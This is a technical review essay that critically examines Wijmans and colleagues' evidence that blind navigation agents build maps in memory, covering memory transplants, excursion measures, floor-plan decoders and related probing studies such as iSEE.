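Wijmans and colleagues point out that the second agent's SPL of 85 is about the same as the 84 of the best sighted agents they knew of on this task. Their conclusion that the blind agent's memories are "as valuable as having vision" overstates the result.

A sighted agent scores 84 on its first visit to a building, while the second blind agent scores 85 only after another agent has found the goal, and that score leaves out the first agent's walk. On a 10-metre route, the first blind agent would walk roughly 15 metres and the second roughly 12, while a sighted agent with a depth camera would walk about 11 metres once. A fairer comparison would also give the sighted agent a second visit, although it would have little room to improve.

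The scores also cover different episodes. The sighted agent gets a zero whenever it fails, including when the building or route is unusually difficult. The second agent is tested only on episodes where the first agent succeeded.

Adding vision produces a larger gain than adding the first agent's memory. Cameras raise a blind agent's score on its first visit from 62.9 to 84, or 21 points, while the memory raises a second agent's score from about 72 to 85, or about 13 points. The comparison is rough because the sighted agent trained on a larger collection of buildings. The results do support the conclusion that one blind walk can leave behind enough information to make the next walk nearly as efficient as a sighted one.

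### Fewer detours and new ground

To find out how the second agent saves distance, Wijmans and colleagues hand-labelled excursions, stretches of path that roughly form a loop, in 216 randomly chosen test episodes. The first agent made at least one excursion in 62% of the episodes and averaged 0.95 per episode. A typical excursion took 101 steps and covered 8.23 metres, so skipping one could save the second agent considerable distance.

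They then compared the paths of the two agents with a measure called the Chamfer distance. For two paths A and B, it is

D(A, B) = the average, over all points on A, of the walking distance to the nearest point on B

The order matters. If the first agent explores a dead end that the second agent skips, the points in the dead end are far from the second agent's path, so D(first, second) is large. But every point on the second agent's path may still lie on the first agent's path, in which case D(second, first) is zero. Wijmans and colleagues therefore define

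excursion removal = D(first, second) − D(second, first)

Suppose the first agent walks along a 10-metre corridor but goes 4 metres into a side passage and back, for a total of 18 metres. The second agent walks straight down the corridor. The 8 metres walked in the side passage are on average 2 metres from the second agent's path, so D(first, second) is (8 × 2)/18, or about 0.89 metres. D(second, first) is zero, so excursion removal is 0.89 metres.

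Excursion removal was more than twice as high with the trained agent's memory as with either control:

| Memory at the start | SPL, S to T | Excursion removal, S to T | Excursion removal, T to S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | about 72 | 0.21 m | 0.21 m |
| Untrained network | about 72 | 0.23 m | 0.25 m |
| Trained agent | 85.0 | 0.52 m | 0.51 m |

If the empty-memory agent navigated just like the first agent, it would make as many excursions as it avoided, and the two distances should cancel out on average on the way from S to T. Its positive value of 0.21 suggests that it makes fewer excursions than the first agent even without any memory to help it, which fits the unexplained 6 points of SPL. The memory therefore accounts for about 0.3 of the 0.52 metres.

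Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the second agent is more efficient because it leaves out the first agent's excursions. That is plausible, and a decoder also shows that the first agent's memory retains excursions poorly. But almost any gain in efficiency would raise this measure, so it cannot be used to determine what kind of memory makes the gain possible.

An animal can skip loops with very little knowledge of space. *Functional Considerations in Animal Navigation* describes how an animal following a scent trail could do this by taking the branch with the strongest scent wherever the trail crosses itself. The rule works only in the original direction, unless an animal has laid a second trail on top, and it never produces any other kind of shortcut. The second agent is more capable because it does equally well in both directions and leaves the old path.

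Wijmans and colleagues measured how far the second agent strays from the first agent's path using D(second, first) alone, in episodes where the first agent's SPL was below its average of 62.9. The second agent was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on that path when going from S to T, and 0.55 metres on the way back. They interpret this as the second agent inferring that floor the first agent never crossed is free of obstacles, for example when it crosses a room diagonally after the first agent followed two of the walls.

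An average of 0.32 metres is only slightly more than one forward step. The second agent may waver around the old path all the time, or it may mostly keep to the path but sometimes cut a corner. Corner-cutting is quite possible. In a room of 3 by 4 metres, a diagonal walk is on average about 0.86 metres from the nearer of the two walls that meet in the corner it cuts off. If a little over a third of the second agent's path consisted of such diagonals and the rest retraced the old path, the average would be 0.32 metres.

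However, Wijmans and colleagues report no control for this measure. An agent with an empty memory would also leave the old path, because it would not know where the path was. The distance is therefore evidence of inference only when combined with the higher SPL. The second agent leaves the path and still arrives sooner, which an agent wandering at random would not do.

### Walking from memory alone

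In all these tests the second agent still had its position-and-heading sensor. Wijmans and colleagues also ran an experiment with the sensor's readings set to zero, which left the second agent with only the transplanted memory and its own last action. It then had to track its position by counting its moves, which is possible in principle because every unobstructed move in the simulator has exactly the same length. But without position readings the agent cannot notice a collision, so if it hits an unexpected wall, its count will be wrong from then on.

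The second agent needed help to learn this, so Wijmans and colleagues scaled its reward for progress to the length of the route and added a reward for turning towards the shortest path. Without the added reward, the agents going from T to S had trouble learning to turn around, even though they almost always started out facing the wrong way.

With the first agent's memory, the second agent often completed routes of up to 5 metres. Going back from T to S was easier. Wijmans and colleagues attribute this to the starting heading, since the agent could make progress just by turning around and going forward. It did not have this advantage going from S to T, so the memory must have supplied at least a rough direction.

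Success over such short distances does not require much of a map, since a direction, a distance and perhaps one turn would often be enough for a 5-metre route. Wijmans and colleagues also give no results for an empty or untrained memory here, so it is hard to tell how much an agent could achieve with general habits and the heading alone. The experiment does show that the memory is useful for more than interpreting new position readings.

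### Do shortcuts require a map?

Georgia Tech quotes Wijmans as saying that the group's hypothesis is "true, or at the very least along the right direction", and that training resulted in mapping. The main argument is that the second agent takes shortcuts, but these have a simpler explanation that requires only known coordinates and a remembered route.

The second agent could take all the shortcuts in the experiment without storing the shape of any room. Suppose the first agent's memory contains little more than the coordinates of three doorways that led to the goal. The second agent knows its own position, so it can walk straight to each doorway in turn. This route will usually cross rooms diagonally, and it will skip every dead end because none are on the list. The agent can also go from T to S by using the list in reverse. If it bumps into a table, it can fall back on the wall-following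 that any blind agent learns.

Biologists have had the same difficulty with animals. Bennett (1996), in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps*, argued that a shortcut is evidence for a cognitive map only if three simpler explanations are ruled out: the animal has taken the route before, it is using path integration, or it recognises a familiar landmark from a new angle and walks towards it. Bennett found no study of any species that had excluded all three. Even Menzel's chimpanzees, in an enclosure they knew well, could have walked towards landmarks near the food.

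The blind agent does well on two of these points. The second agent has never been in the building, and much of its gain comes from skipping parts of the first agent's walk, the only one it could have information about. It also cannot see landmarks. But its sensor still does path integration for it, an ability Bennett wanted experimenters to exclude.

Path integration has proved hard to rule out in animals. Bouchekioua and Blaisdell (2021), in *Spatial inference without a cognitive map*, counted only three studies that had done so, all of which found that animals took new routes. They still did not conclude that the animals had a map. They proposed a model that combines path integration with higher-order associative learning. In this kind of learning, an animal links two things it has never encountered together through something they have in common.

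Other researchers accept a shortcut based on path integration as evidence for a map. In *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice*, mice learned to walk from home to one food site and then to another. The researchers tested whether the mice could go directly from the second site to the first, a route they had never practised. This would not meet Bennett's standard, because the vector subtraction that explains the desert ants' new routes could also explain this one.

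The evidence for shortcuts is stronger in the networks than in Tolman's rats. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviews the original experiment and its 12 published replications, which together comprise 47 experiments with rats, monkeys and humans. Subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of them. The blind agents' results are averages over five pairs of agents and hundreds of episodes, with narrow margins of error. The second agent almost certainly takes shorter routes, but it is uncertain what information it needs to do so.

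Wijmans and colleagues define a map broadly enough that a list of doorways would count, since it represents space and supports shortcuts. The transplant is good evidence for a map in this sense, but under this definition the conclusion follows almost directly from the observation. The definition also leaves open whether the memory contains anything like a floor plan, and in their appendix they make no claim about how the network stores the information.

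Different tests could show whether the memory holds more than a route. S and T are the two ends of the first agent's walk, so the second agent needs only a remembered route to get between them. The experimenters could instead send the second agent to a room that the first agent passed through on an excursion, or start it in a part of the building away from the route. They could also block a doorway that the first agent used and see whether the second agent heads for another one. A list of doorways on the way to T would help little in any of these cases. Such a list would also contain no walls, so the experimenters could look for walls in the memory directly by training a decoder to draw the floor plan.

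## Floor plans read out of the blind agent's memory

Wijmans and colleagues trained a decoder to draw an occupancy map from the first agent's final memory. These maps matched the real buildings much better than maps drawn from an untrained network's memory. However, some of what the decoder drew may come from what it learned about homes in general rather than from the agent's memory.

### How the decoder draws a plan

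The decoder receives the 3,072 numbers in the agent's memory and produces a top-down grid of 96 by 96 cells. The calculation has three stages:

1. Two ordinary network layers turn the 3,072 numbers into 4,608, which the decoder arranges as a coarse grid of 6 by 6 cells with 128 numbers in each.
2. Further layers, which compute each cell from its neighbours, double the resolution four times, from 6 cells a side to 96. They also receive each cell's coordinates, so they can treat different parts of the plan differently.
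3. A last layer gives each of the 9,216 cells two scores, one for "walkable" and one for "blocked".

Wijmans and colleagues limited the predictions to places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. The decoder therefore didn't have to predict rooms at the other end of the house, but the predictions still covered plenty of floor that the agent never touched. Researchers who later decoded maps from a real robot's memory also limited them to the area around the robot.

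The decoder's training data came from 30 evenly spaced moments in each of the agent's walks through the training buildings. The test used only the final memory from each of 5,000 episodes, in buildings that neither the agent nor the decoder had trained on. Wijmans and colleagues also used these validation buildings to decide when to stop training the decoder. That may have raised the scores a little, but it would have raised them for trained and untrained memories alike.

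### Scoring a floor plan

They scored the maps by intersection over union, or IoU, a standard measure of how well two shapes overlap:

IoU = (cells in both P and T) / (cells in P or T or both)

For walkable floor, P is the set of cells the decoder marks as floor, and T is the set of cells that are floor in the real building. In the invented grid below, a corridor two cells wide runs down columns B and C. Each cell shows whether it is floor in the prediction, the real building, both or neither.

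| Row | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | neither | both | both | neither |
| 2 | neither | both | real only | neither |
| 3 | predicted only | both | real only | neither |
| 4 | predicted only | both | real only | neither |

Five cells are floor in both the real and decoded plans, three are floor only in the real plan, and two are floor only in the decoded plan. The IoU is therefore 5/10, or 50%. It excludes the six cells that are floor in neither plan. Accuracy counts those cells as correct, so it is higher, at 11/16 or 69%.

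The decoder reached an average IoU of 32.5% using the trained agent's memory, while a decoder of the same kind reached 12.5% using the untrained network's memory. In a statistical test, the probability of such a difference arising by chance was at most 1 in 100,000.

If the decoder marks about as many floor cells as there really are, an IoU of 32.5% means that roughly 49% of the cells it marks are correct, and an IoU of 12.5% means that roughly 22% are. Wijmans and colleagues write that the memory holds the information needed to decode "accurate occupancy maps", which is generous for plans with about half their floor in the wrong place. The main text of the paper shows an average plan and a good one. The appendix adds a very poor one, with the comment that the decoder sometimes makes large mistakes.

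The 32.5% is also hard to judge without knowing what a decoder would score by marking every cell as floor. In the invented grid, marking all 16 cells as floor would give an IoU of 8/16, or 50%, the same as the decoder that found part of the corridor. On the real plans, this guess would score the share of the area that is floor. Wijmans and colleagues don't report that share, or say whether their IoU covers walkable cells, blocked cells or an average of the two. If it covers walkable cells and more than a third of the area is floor, the guess would score higher than the decoder reading the trained agent's memory.

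A memory that yields a low IoU could still be informative, because the decoder was not trained to maximise IoU. Its training penalised errors on blocked cells three times as heavily as errors on walkable ones, so it does best to mark a cell as floor only if the chance that it is floor exceeds 75%. If the memory gives the decoder little information, few cells will pass that threshold, and the decoder will mark very little floor and get a low IoU. This could partly explain why the untrained network's memory scored only 12.5%, in which case the 20-point gap exaggerates the difference in information.

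A measure that weights walkable and blocked cells equally would be a useful check. Wijmans and colleagues report one only for an agent with a depth camera, where it contradicted the IoU result.

### How much of the plan could come from the path

In one of the published examples, the agent walks close to a wall and the decoder draws a second wall parallel to it, making a corridor. The blind agent could not have seen the second wall, so the decoder probably inferred it from the usual layout of homes. Wijmans and colleagues write that predicting unvisited places also takes knowledge of how buildings are laid out, so the agent's memory is necessary but not enough on its own.

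Networks can learn such regularities. *Occupancy Anticipation for Efficient Exploration and Navigation* (2020) describes a navigation system designed to do so, which uses colour and depth images to infer where the floor is free beyond the camera's view. It anticipated the layout significantly better than strong competing methods.

The memory may therefore give the decoder little more than the path. Everywhere the agent has walked is floor, and a decoder that has learned about homes can add a margin on either side. For a straight 10-metre walk, the area within 2.5 metres of the path is about 70 square metres. If 40% of that, or 28 square metres, is floor, and a decoder marks only a one-metre-wide strip along the path, all of it real floor, its IoU is 10/28, or 36%. If 60% is floor, the IoU is 24%. These floor shares are invented, but with shares in this range, a decoder given only the path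 might plausibly score about 32.5%.

Wijmans and colleagues did not train a decoder on the path alone. This would have taken little extra work, since they had already recorded the paths, and two versions would be worth running. In the first, the decoder would receive the complete record of goal, positions, headings and actions. The agent's memory is computed from this record, so it cannot contain more information about the building, and a good enough decoder would show the highest score any memory could support. In the second, the decoder would receive only the places the agent visited, not where it pushed against something. If the agent's memory led to better plans than this path did, the memory would have to contain something more, most likely the places where the agent met obstacles.

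The untrained-network control can't replace this experiment, because the untrained network forgets so quickly that its decoder has to draw the plan without information about most of the path. The 20-point gap is good evidence that the agent learned through training to remember where it has been, but weak evidence that it stores where the walls are.

One could build a control that forgets less, using a random network that retains old readings for as long as the blind agent's trained network does. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which measures how much of its input each layer of a network preserves, similarly uses random networks that keep one property of the trained weights and randomise the rest. If the floor plans read out of the random network's memory were equally good, long retention would be enough to explain the result.

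### How powerful a decoder may be

Researchers who decode grammar from language models have the same problem. A powerful decoder may succeed largely through what it learned in its own training. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang compared decoders to "craftspeople", whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. Earlier researchers had compared decoders to thermometers.

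Hewitt and Liang proposed testing each decoder on a control task that only the decoder could learn. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for parts of speech. It gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and relabels the whole text to match, so "walk" might become a preposition wherever it occurs. Training should not lead a language model to store these labels, so a decoder that gets them right has presumably memorised them word by word. The decoder's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus that on the control task. If selectivity is low, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, we can't tell whether the decoder relied on the structure of interest or on something irrelevant.

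Hewitt and Liang found that simple decoders were more selective than multi-layer ones when identifying parts of speech, with similar accuracy. Multi-layer decoders were more accurate on a harder task, finding which words in a sentence depend on each other. Changing their design could make them more selective with little loss of accuracy, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, often did not help. The floor-plan decoder has many layers and uses dropout.

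Control tasks also have problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that prompts the language model for the answer instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.5% on random parts of speech, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. It therefore looked like the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the paper had indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a model cannot contain the information needed for a random task. If the model does contain it, a high control score is weak evidence about the decoder.

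A control task of this kind would not be much use for floor plans. It detects memorisation, and memorising the training buildings would not help a decoder reconstruct the plans of new ones. General knowledge about homes is the greater concern because it carries over to new buildings.

A control from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) would be more useful. There, decoders take a language model's internal state from a point in a written chain of reasoning and predict whether transplanting it will succeed. Transplants from early in the chain succeed more often, so a decoder could do well just by detecting how early a state is. The researchers therefore shuffled the transplant outcomes among states from the same position and trained control decoders on the shuffled data. In the layers they focused on, all 50 real decoders beat their controls,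 so the real decoders were using more than position.

The same idea would work for the blind agent. One could group episodes with similarly shaped paths, then shuffle the floor plans within each group. A decoder that relied only on the shape of the path would do about as well with the shuffled plans as with the real ones.

Researchers still disagree about how powerful a decoder should be. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, some prefer the simplest decoder, so that any success reflects the network under study. Others prefer the most powerful one, because a weak decoder underestimates the information available.

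A powerful decoder can test whether anyone could reconstruct a floor plan from the blind agent's memory, but a simple one is better for testing whether the agent has already worked out the plan. Wijmans and colleagues used a simple weighted sum to detect collisions, but for floor plans they report only the powerful decoder. Their result therefore shows that the memory contains information useful for reconstructing a plan, but doesn't establish whether the agent has assembled that information into one.

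*Beyond Decodability* (2026) recommends working in the opposite direction, predicting a network's internal numbers from facts about the world, as neuroscientists often do with brain activity. One could predict the blind agent's memory from the places it visited, then again with the positions of nearby walls added. If adding the walls improved the prediction, the memory would have to reflect more than the places visited.

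### Where the agent was and where it will be

The memory appears to contain at least part of the path. Wijmans and colleagues trained small three-layer decoders to predict where the agent had been k steps earlier, for values of k up to 256. The decoders give this position as a displacement from the current one, such as "four metres back and one to the left". For positions 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 metre.

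They compared this with a chance level of 3.2 metres, which they found by training other decoders on memories from the wrong episodes. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which tests language models for geographical knowledge, has a convenient way to express such a comparison:

error reduction = 1 − (decoder's error / control's error)

A value of 0 means the decoder is no better than the control, and 1 means it is perfect. For the blind agent, the value is 1 − 1.0/3.2, or 69%.

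Wijmans and colleagues also give a relative error, which divides each error by the distance between the agent's two positions. It was 0.55, compared with 1.0 by chance, so by this measure the reduction is only 45%. A decoder that always predicted no movement would have a relative error of exactly 1.0. The chance decoders probably learned to predict something close to that, since they had no useful information about the direction.

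The comparison with chance may overstate how far back the agent's memory reaches. A memory from the wrong episode lacks the agent's current position, which is a strong clue to its earlier positions because every episode begins at the origin. For example, an agent at step 120 was at step 20 a hundred steps earlier and, at its usual 9 centimetres per step, had walked less than two metres. From the current position alone, a decoder could predict that the agent had been near the start and would rarely be far off.

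A better control would give the decoder either the current readings alone or the memory of an untrained network, which always contains the latest readings. Wijmans and colleagues report neither for this test. The experiments with a limited memory are stronger evidence that the agent retains old information.

The same kind of decoder, trained to predict the agent's future position, had smaller errors than chance ten steps ahead. Predicting this doesn't require the agent to have much of a plan. Ten steps cover about a metre on average, and the agent needs eighteen actions to turn around, so its heading alone is a good guide to where it will be.

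When predicting further ahead, the decoder was no better than chance in absolute error and worse than chance in relative error. Wijmans and colleagues found that the large errors come from episodes in which the agent turns back. If the decoder predicts that the agent will be three metres further on, but the agent returns to within 20 centimetres of where it was, the absolute error is about three metres and the relative error is about 15, so a few such cases can dominate an average.

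They argue that the agent could not have known it would turn back, because an agent trained to arrive quickly would not knowingly enter a dead end. The result fits that explanation and also suggests that the memory contains no reliable picture of the building ahead, at least where the agent is about to go wrong.

### Are excursions forgotten?

The decoders for past positions did worse on the agent's excursions. Wijmans and colleagues first noticed this in pictures from another decoder, which had the same design as the floor-plan decoder and was trained to mark every place the agent had visited. In the example they show, it was less confident about the places on an excursion than about the rest of the path.

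To measure the effect, they compared the relative error for positions on excursions with that for positions on stretches of path without excursions, using the 216 episodes in which they had labelled excursions by hand. Positions on excursions were harder to decode, but those in the last tenth of each excursion, which they call the exit, were considerably easier. They compare the exit to a landmark.

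Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the map depends on the task. An agent with limited memory has to discard some information, and remembering a detour into a dead end does little to help it reach the goal. This explanation also fits the second agent's shorter routes in the transplant experiment.

Part of the effect may come from how the paper measures error. Relative error divides by the distance between the agent's current and past positions, and a loop brings the agent back near places it has recently been. Suppose an agent has just finished a 100-step excursion, four metres out and four metres back. Eighty steps ago it was only 1.6 metres from its current position, so a one-metre error gives a relative error of about 0.6. On a straight walk it would have been about seven metres away, and the same error would give 0.14. Excursions would therefore score worse even if the memory retained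 them equally well. The paper does not give errors in metres for each type of path, which would settle this. The pictures of visited places do not have this problem, but they are only examples.

Excursions may also be harder to store. A straight walk can be reconstructed from its two ends, but a loop needs several more points. A network that compressed every part of its path in the same way would therefore lose more detail on loops, even if it had not learned that they are useless. The decoder could contribute too. If it was trained mostly on paths that lead steadily onwards, it will tend to predict a position on such a path when the memory is unclear. An exit lies close to where the main path resumes, so that prediction would often be nearly right, which could explain why exits are easier to decode.

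Two tests could separate these explanations. The first would compare excursions with equally winding stretches that led towards the goal. If both were equally hard to decode, their shape would be the likely cause. The second would check whether a decoder can locate an excursion accurately just after it ends, and whether that accuracy then fades faster than it does for the rest of the path. Faster fading would be much better evidence of forgetting than a high error alone.

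The agent should not forget an excursion completely while still looking for its goal, because it might enter the same dead end again. It could remember that a doorway leads nowhere and discard the shape of the room behind it. The agent would then seem to have forgotten the excursion if researchers tried to decode its exact past positions, even though its memory still held the useful part.

Testing whether the map depends on the task also requires a second task for comparison. One could train the same network to visit as many rooms as possible, or to return to any place it had passed, and then decode its excursions from its memory. If it retained excursions better than the point-goal agent does, on paths of similar shape, the task would be the likely reason.

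## Sighted agents in simulated homes

The blind agent has to remember obstacles because it can only find them by bumping into them. An agent with a camera can look again, so it may have much less reason to store a building's layout. In an appendix, Wijmans and colleagues applied their floor-plan decoder to a sighted agent, a version of the 2019 DD-PPO agent that had a depth camera and had trained only in Gibson buildings. The result was inconclusive. This matters for their larger claim that networks without a mapping component navigate well because they learn to build maps, since the networks whose success they wanted to explain could see.

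### Two scores that disagree

Apart from using only Gibson buildings, the procedure was the same as for the blind agent, including the untrained-network control. The two measures of accuracy favoured different memories:

| Memory | IoU | Class-balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained depth-camera agent | 40.1% | 61.8% |
| Untrained network | 42.9% | 53.1% |

Wijmans and colleagues write that the untrained network outperformed the trained one, but they list the lower IoU first. The higher figure, 42.9%, must therefore belong to the untrained network.

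Class-balanced accuracy gives floor and blocked cells equal weight, however many there are of each:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of floor cells marked "floor" + share of blocked cells marked "blocked")

A decoder that marks every cell as floor gets all the floor cells right and all the blocked cells wrong, so it scores 50%, although its IoU may be quite high. An invented plan with 42 floor cells and 58 blocked cells shows how this can reverse a ranking:

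| Invented decoder | Floor cells marked as floor | Blocked cells marked as floor | IoU | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks nearly everything as floor | 40 of 42 | 52 of 58 | 40/94 = 43% | (95% + 10%)/2 = 53% |
| Tells them apart, with many errors | 25 of 42 | 21 of 58 | 25/63 = 40% | (60% + 64%)/2 = 62% |

The first decoder has the higher IoU, even though its output contains almost no information about where the floor is. Both rows come within a percentage point of the published scores, so marking too many cells as floor is enough to explain the disagreement. It may not be the actual cause, because the same arithmetic works if the published IoU covers blocked cells and the decoder marks too many cells as blocked.

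Balanced accuracy is the more informative measure here. The untrained network's 53.1% is barely above the 50% that guessing would give, so its higher IoU does not indicate a good floor plan. The trained agent's memory probably contains more information about the layout, though its balanced accuracy of 61.8% is still low.

Some of that lead may come from the last depth image. The decoder reads the memory at the end of the episode, when the agent has just seen the space around the goal, and a trained vision network presumably extracts more from that view than a random network does. Scoring the decoder only on places outside the final view would show whether the memory also holds information from earlier in the episode.

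Wijmans and colleagues conclude that if sighted agents keep a map, it is considerably harder to decode than the blind agent's. They base this on the comparison with the control. The sighted agent's IoU of 40.1% is higher than the blind agent's 32.5%, although the buildings were different. They don't report balanced accuracy, the better measure, for the blind agent, so the two agents can't be compared on it.

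The researchers also could not repeat the memory transplant, their main evidence for the blind agent, with sighted agents. The test depends on the second agent finding a shorter path than the first, and an agent with an SPL of about 94 leaves at most about 6 points to gain. Giving the sighted agent's memory to a blind second agent might have worked, because blind agents that started with an empty memory reached an SPL of about 72, leaving plenty of room for a useful memory to help.

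### Does an easier solution prevent a map?

To explain the mixed result, Wijmans and colleagues conjecture that map-building emerges only if the learning problem has no "trivial" solution, because reinforcement learning tends to settle on one when it exists. An agent with a depth camera could perhaps do well by heading for whichever visible opening lies closest to the direction of the goal, then looking again, which takes very little memory. Once the agent gets nearly all the available reward this way, a map can add little more, so training barely reinforces one. The blind agent can't see openings, so it can't use this strategy.

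The blind agents trained in a single building fit the conjecture, since they memorised routes instead of learning a strategy that worked elsewhere. But comparing the blind and sighted agents is a weak test, because they also differed in network design and training buildings. A stronger test would be to train a single network design in the same buildings with cameras of different ranges, from a few centimetres to several metres. If the conjecture is right, floor plans should become harder to decode as the range increases.

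*Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (Lin, Yiu and Leibold, 2025) did vary the input, though for a different purpose. It gave a visually guided agent a memory that passes each input along a chain of units, keeping it available for many steps. This memory outperformed an LSTM when the visual input was sparse, with 16 channels and about 2.5% of them active, but not when it was dense. That fits the idea that memory matters more when the senses supply less. However, the agent's units also came to respond in particular places, so vision does not stop a network from representing location. Lin and colleagues built the chain into the network, so this is weaker evidence about what a generic LSTM would learn.

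Wijmans and colleagues also suggest that sighted agents may keep a sparser map, such as a graph in which points stand for places, like rooms or doorways, and links stand for routes between them. The agent could use its camera to find the furniture and the exact position of the walls when it arrived. A decoder trained to draw a detailed floor plan might do badly on such a memory even if the agent relied on it to choose its route.

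*Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*, by Ye, Batra and colleagues, studied an agent trained to find objects, such as a chair, in scanned Matterport3D homes. The agent had colour and depth images and a position-and-heading sensor. Simple weighted sums of the values in its memory gave rough estimates of how much time had passed and how large the goal object had appeared at its most visible. They revealed little about which room the agent was in, how long it had spent in its current location or how far it was from the goal. One might expect to be able to decode the agent's room if it kept a graph of rooms.

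This does not rule out a graph in a good point-goal agent. The memory could have stored the room in a form that a weighted sum can't recover, and the agent wasn't very competent. Even with perfect object labels, it failed in 125 of 300 episodes, sometimes because it kept circling through the same places.

Ye and colleagues also found that agents that could tilt their camera spent most of their steps looking down at the floor, although looking ahead would have given them a better chance of seeing distant objects. The researchers think that plain images of floor disturb the recurrent memory less than changing views of a room. If so, the depth-camera result may instead mean that a sighted agent has trouble preserving a map even when one would be useful. Training a sighted agent on a task that requires memory, such as returning to a place it passed earlier, would help separate the two explanations.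 If a map appeared, the point-goal agent probably lacked a reason to build one.

### Decoding along human paths

Researchers can also use a decoder to look for much smaller facts than a whole floor plan. *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) introduced iSEE, a system that does this for sighted agents in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms. The study compared a point-goal agent with one that had to find an object, such as a bowl. Each agent had a 512-unit GRU as its recurrent memory.

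Both agents received images. The point-goal agent also received the current distance and direction of its goal, instead of position-and-heading readings, and the object-finding agent received the identity of the object. Dwivedi and colleagues trained each agent with two kinds of vision network: a ResNet18 that had already learned to classify photographs and stayed fixed, and a small five-layer network that learned along with the rest of the agent.

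To create paths for recording the agents' memories, the researchers had a person steer through the rooms, exploring them fully and deliberately bumping into things and going back. A good agent seldom collides or revisits a place, so its own walks would contain few examples of either. The researchers then forced every agent, trained or untrained, along these paths and recorded the state of its GRU at each step. This gave 28,000 training samples from 59 walks and 20,000 test samples from 42 walks in other rooms. Every network therefore received views from the same places, but the trained agents might never have taken these paths themselves, which could have put their memories in unusual states.

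At each step, the simulator supplied the facts to decode, including the distance and direction of the goal, the distance from the start, whether the agent had been in this spot before and whether it had just collided. To record nearby obstacles, Dwivedi and colleagues drew three circles around the agent and checked whether it could stand at each of 36 points, spaced 30 degrees apart along the circles.

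The decoders were gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree predicts a fact through a series of tests, such as whether unit 10 is above 0.3 and then whether unit 477 is below zero. Boosting adds trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. These decoders can use combinations of units that a weighted sum would miss.

To find which units mattered to a decoder, Dwivedi and colleagues used SHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory. The value of a unit is the average change in the prediction when that unit becomes available, taken over every order in which the units could be added:

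φᵢ = (1/M!) × Σ [f(units before i, plus i) − f(units before i)]

Here M is the number of units, f is the decoder's expected output given the available units, and the sum runs over all M! orders. Suppose there are only two units and the decoder predicts whether an object is visible. It gives a probability of 0.5 with neither unit, 0.7 with unit A alone, 0.6 with unit B alone and 0.9 with both. Unit A adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.25. Unit B adds 0.1 or 0.2, so its value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.4, the whole rise from 0.5 to 0.9. Averaging the size of these values over the test samples gives a ranking of the units.

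This ranking shows which units the decoder relies on, but the agent may not rely on the same ones. Dwivedi and colleagues recognise this, so they ended with an ablation test in which they fixed the highest-ranked units at their average values and let the agent navigate.

### What training added

The two agents differed greatly in skill and in what the decoders could read from their memories. These are the results for the versions with the ResNet18, unless the last paragraphs of the comparison say otherwise:

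| | Point-goal agent | Object-finding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.925 | 0.458 |
| SPL | 0.755 | 0.23 |
| Free space nearby | Readable all round, but also from untrained networks | Readable mainly in front, better than from untrained networks |
| Distance to goal | Readable, but also from untrained networks | Better than from untrained networks |
| Distance from start | Readable, unlike in untrained networks | Only slightly better than from untrained networks |
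| Places already visited | Not readable | Better than from untrained networks |
| Collisions | Not readable | Little better than from untrained networks |

Finding an object is harder than reaching a given point, partly because no sensor reading shows the agent that it is getting closer. Ye and colleagues note that the DD-PPO design, which had almost solved point-goal navigation, succeeded in only 6% of object-finding episodes in scanned homes.

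For the object-finding agent, the correlation between predicted and actual free space directly ahead was 0.45. Given one free and one blocked case, the decoder would rate the free one higher 75% of the time. Predictions got worse towards the agent's back. A map of the room held in memory should include the space the agent had just left, so the decoder was probably reading mostly the current view.

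Decoders made good predictions in every direction from the point-goal agent's memory, but they also did so from untrained networks, so their accuracy does not show that the agent had learned a map. To find out why, Dwivedi and colleagues disabled one input at a time. When they replaced the goal readings with random noise, the decoders again did best in front of the agent. For the agent with the ResNet18, training did not improve these predictions, evidently because its "untrained" control was random only in the GRU and kept the vision network that had learned from photographs. With the small vision network, whose control was random throughout, training did improve predictions of free space ahead.

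When Dwivedi and colleagues blanked the images instead, leaving only the goal readings, the decoders did better behind the agent than in front. The researchers suggest that if the distance to the goal has just changed, the agent has moved, so the place it came from must be free. Even a random GRU retains its latest readings for a few steps, so a decoder could use them to detect free space behind the agent even if the agent had learned nothing. Decoders could therefore detect free space all around the agent by combining vision in front with recent movement behind, without a stored layout.

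The object-finding agent's record of visited places is better evidence of memory, since the current image can't show where the agent has been. But the agent might simply be tracking how many steps it has taken. After many steps in a small room, it has probably been almost everywhere, so the step count would be a good predictor of whether a spot is new. Ye and colleagues found that their own object-finding agent keeps such a count. Comparing only samples from the same step number would remove this clue.

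The most interesting fact decoded from the point-goal agent's memory is its distance from the start, because no input supplies it. Decoders could not work out this distance from the memories of untrained networks, which also received the distance to the goal, so training must have added something, though it is unclear what. In the version with the small vision network, the unit that SHAP ranked highest for the distance from the start hardly changed, with a variance of 4.9 × 10⁻⁹. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that the decoder combined nearly constant units with units for the distance to the goal.

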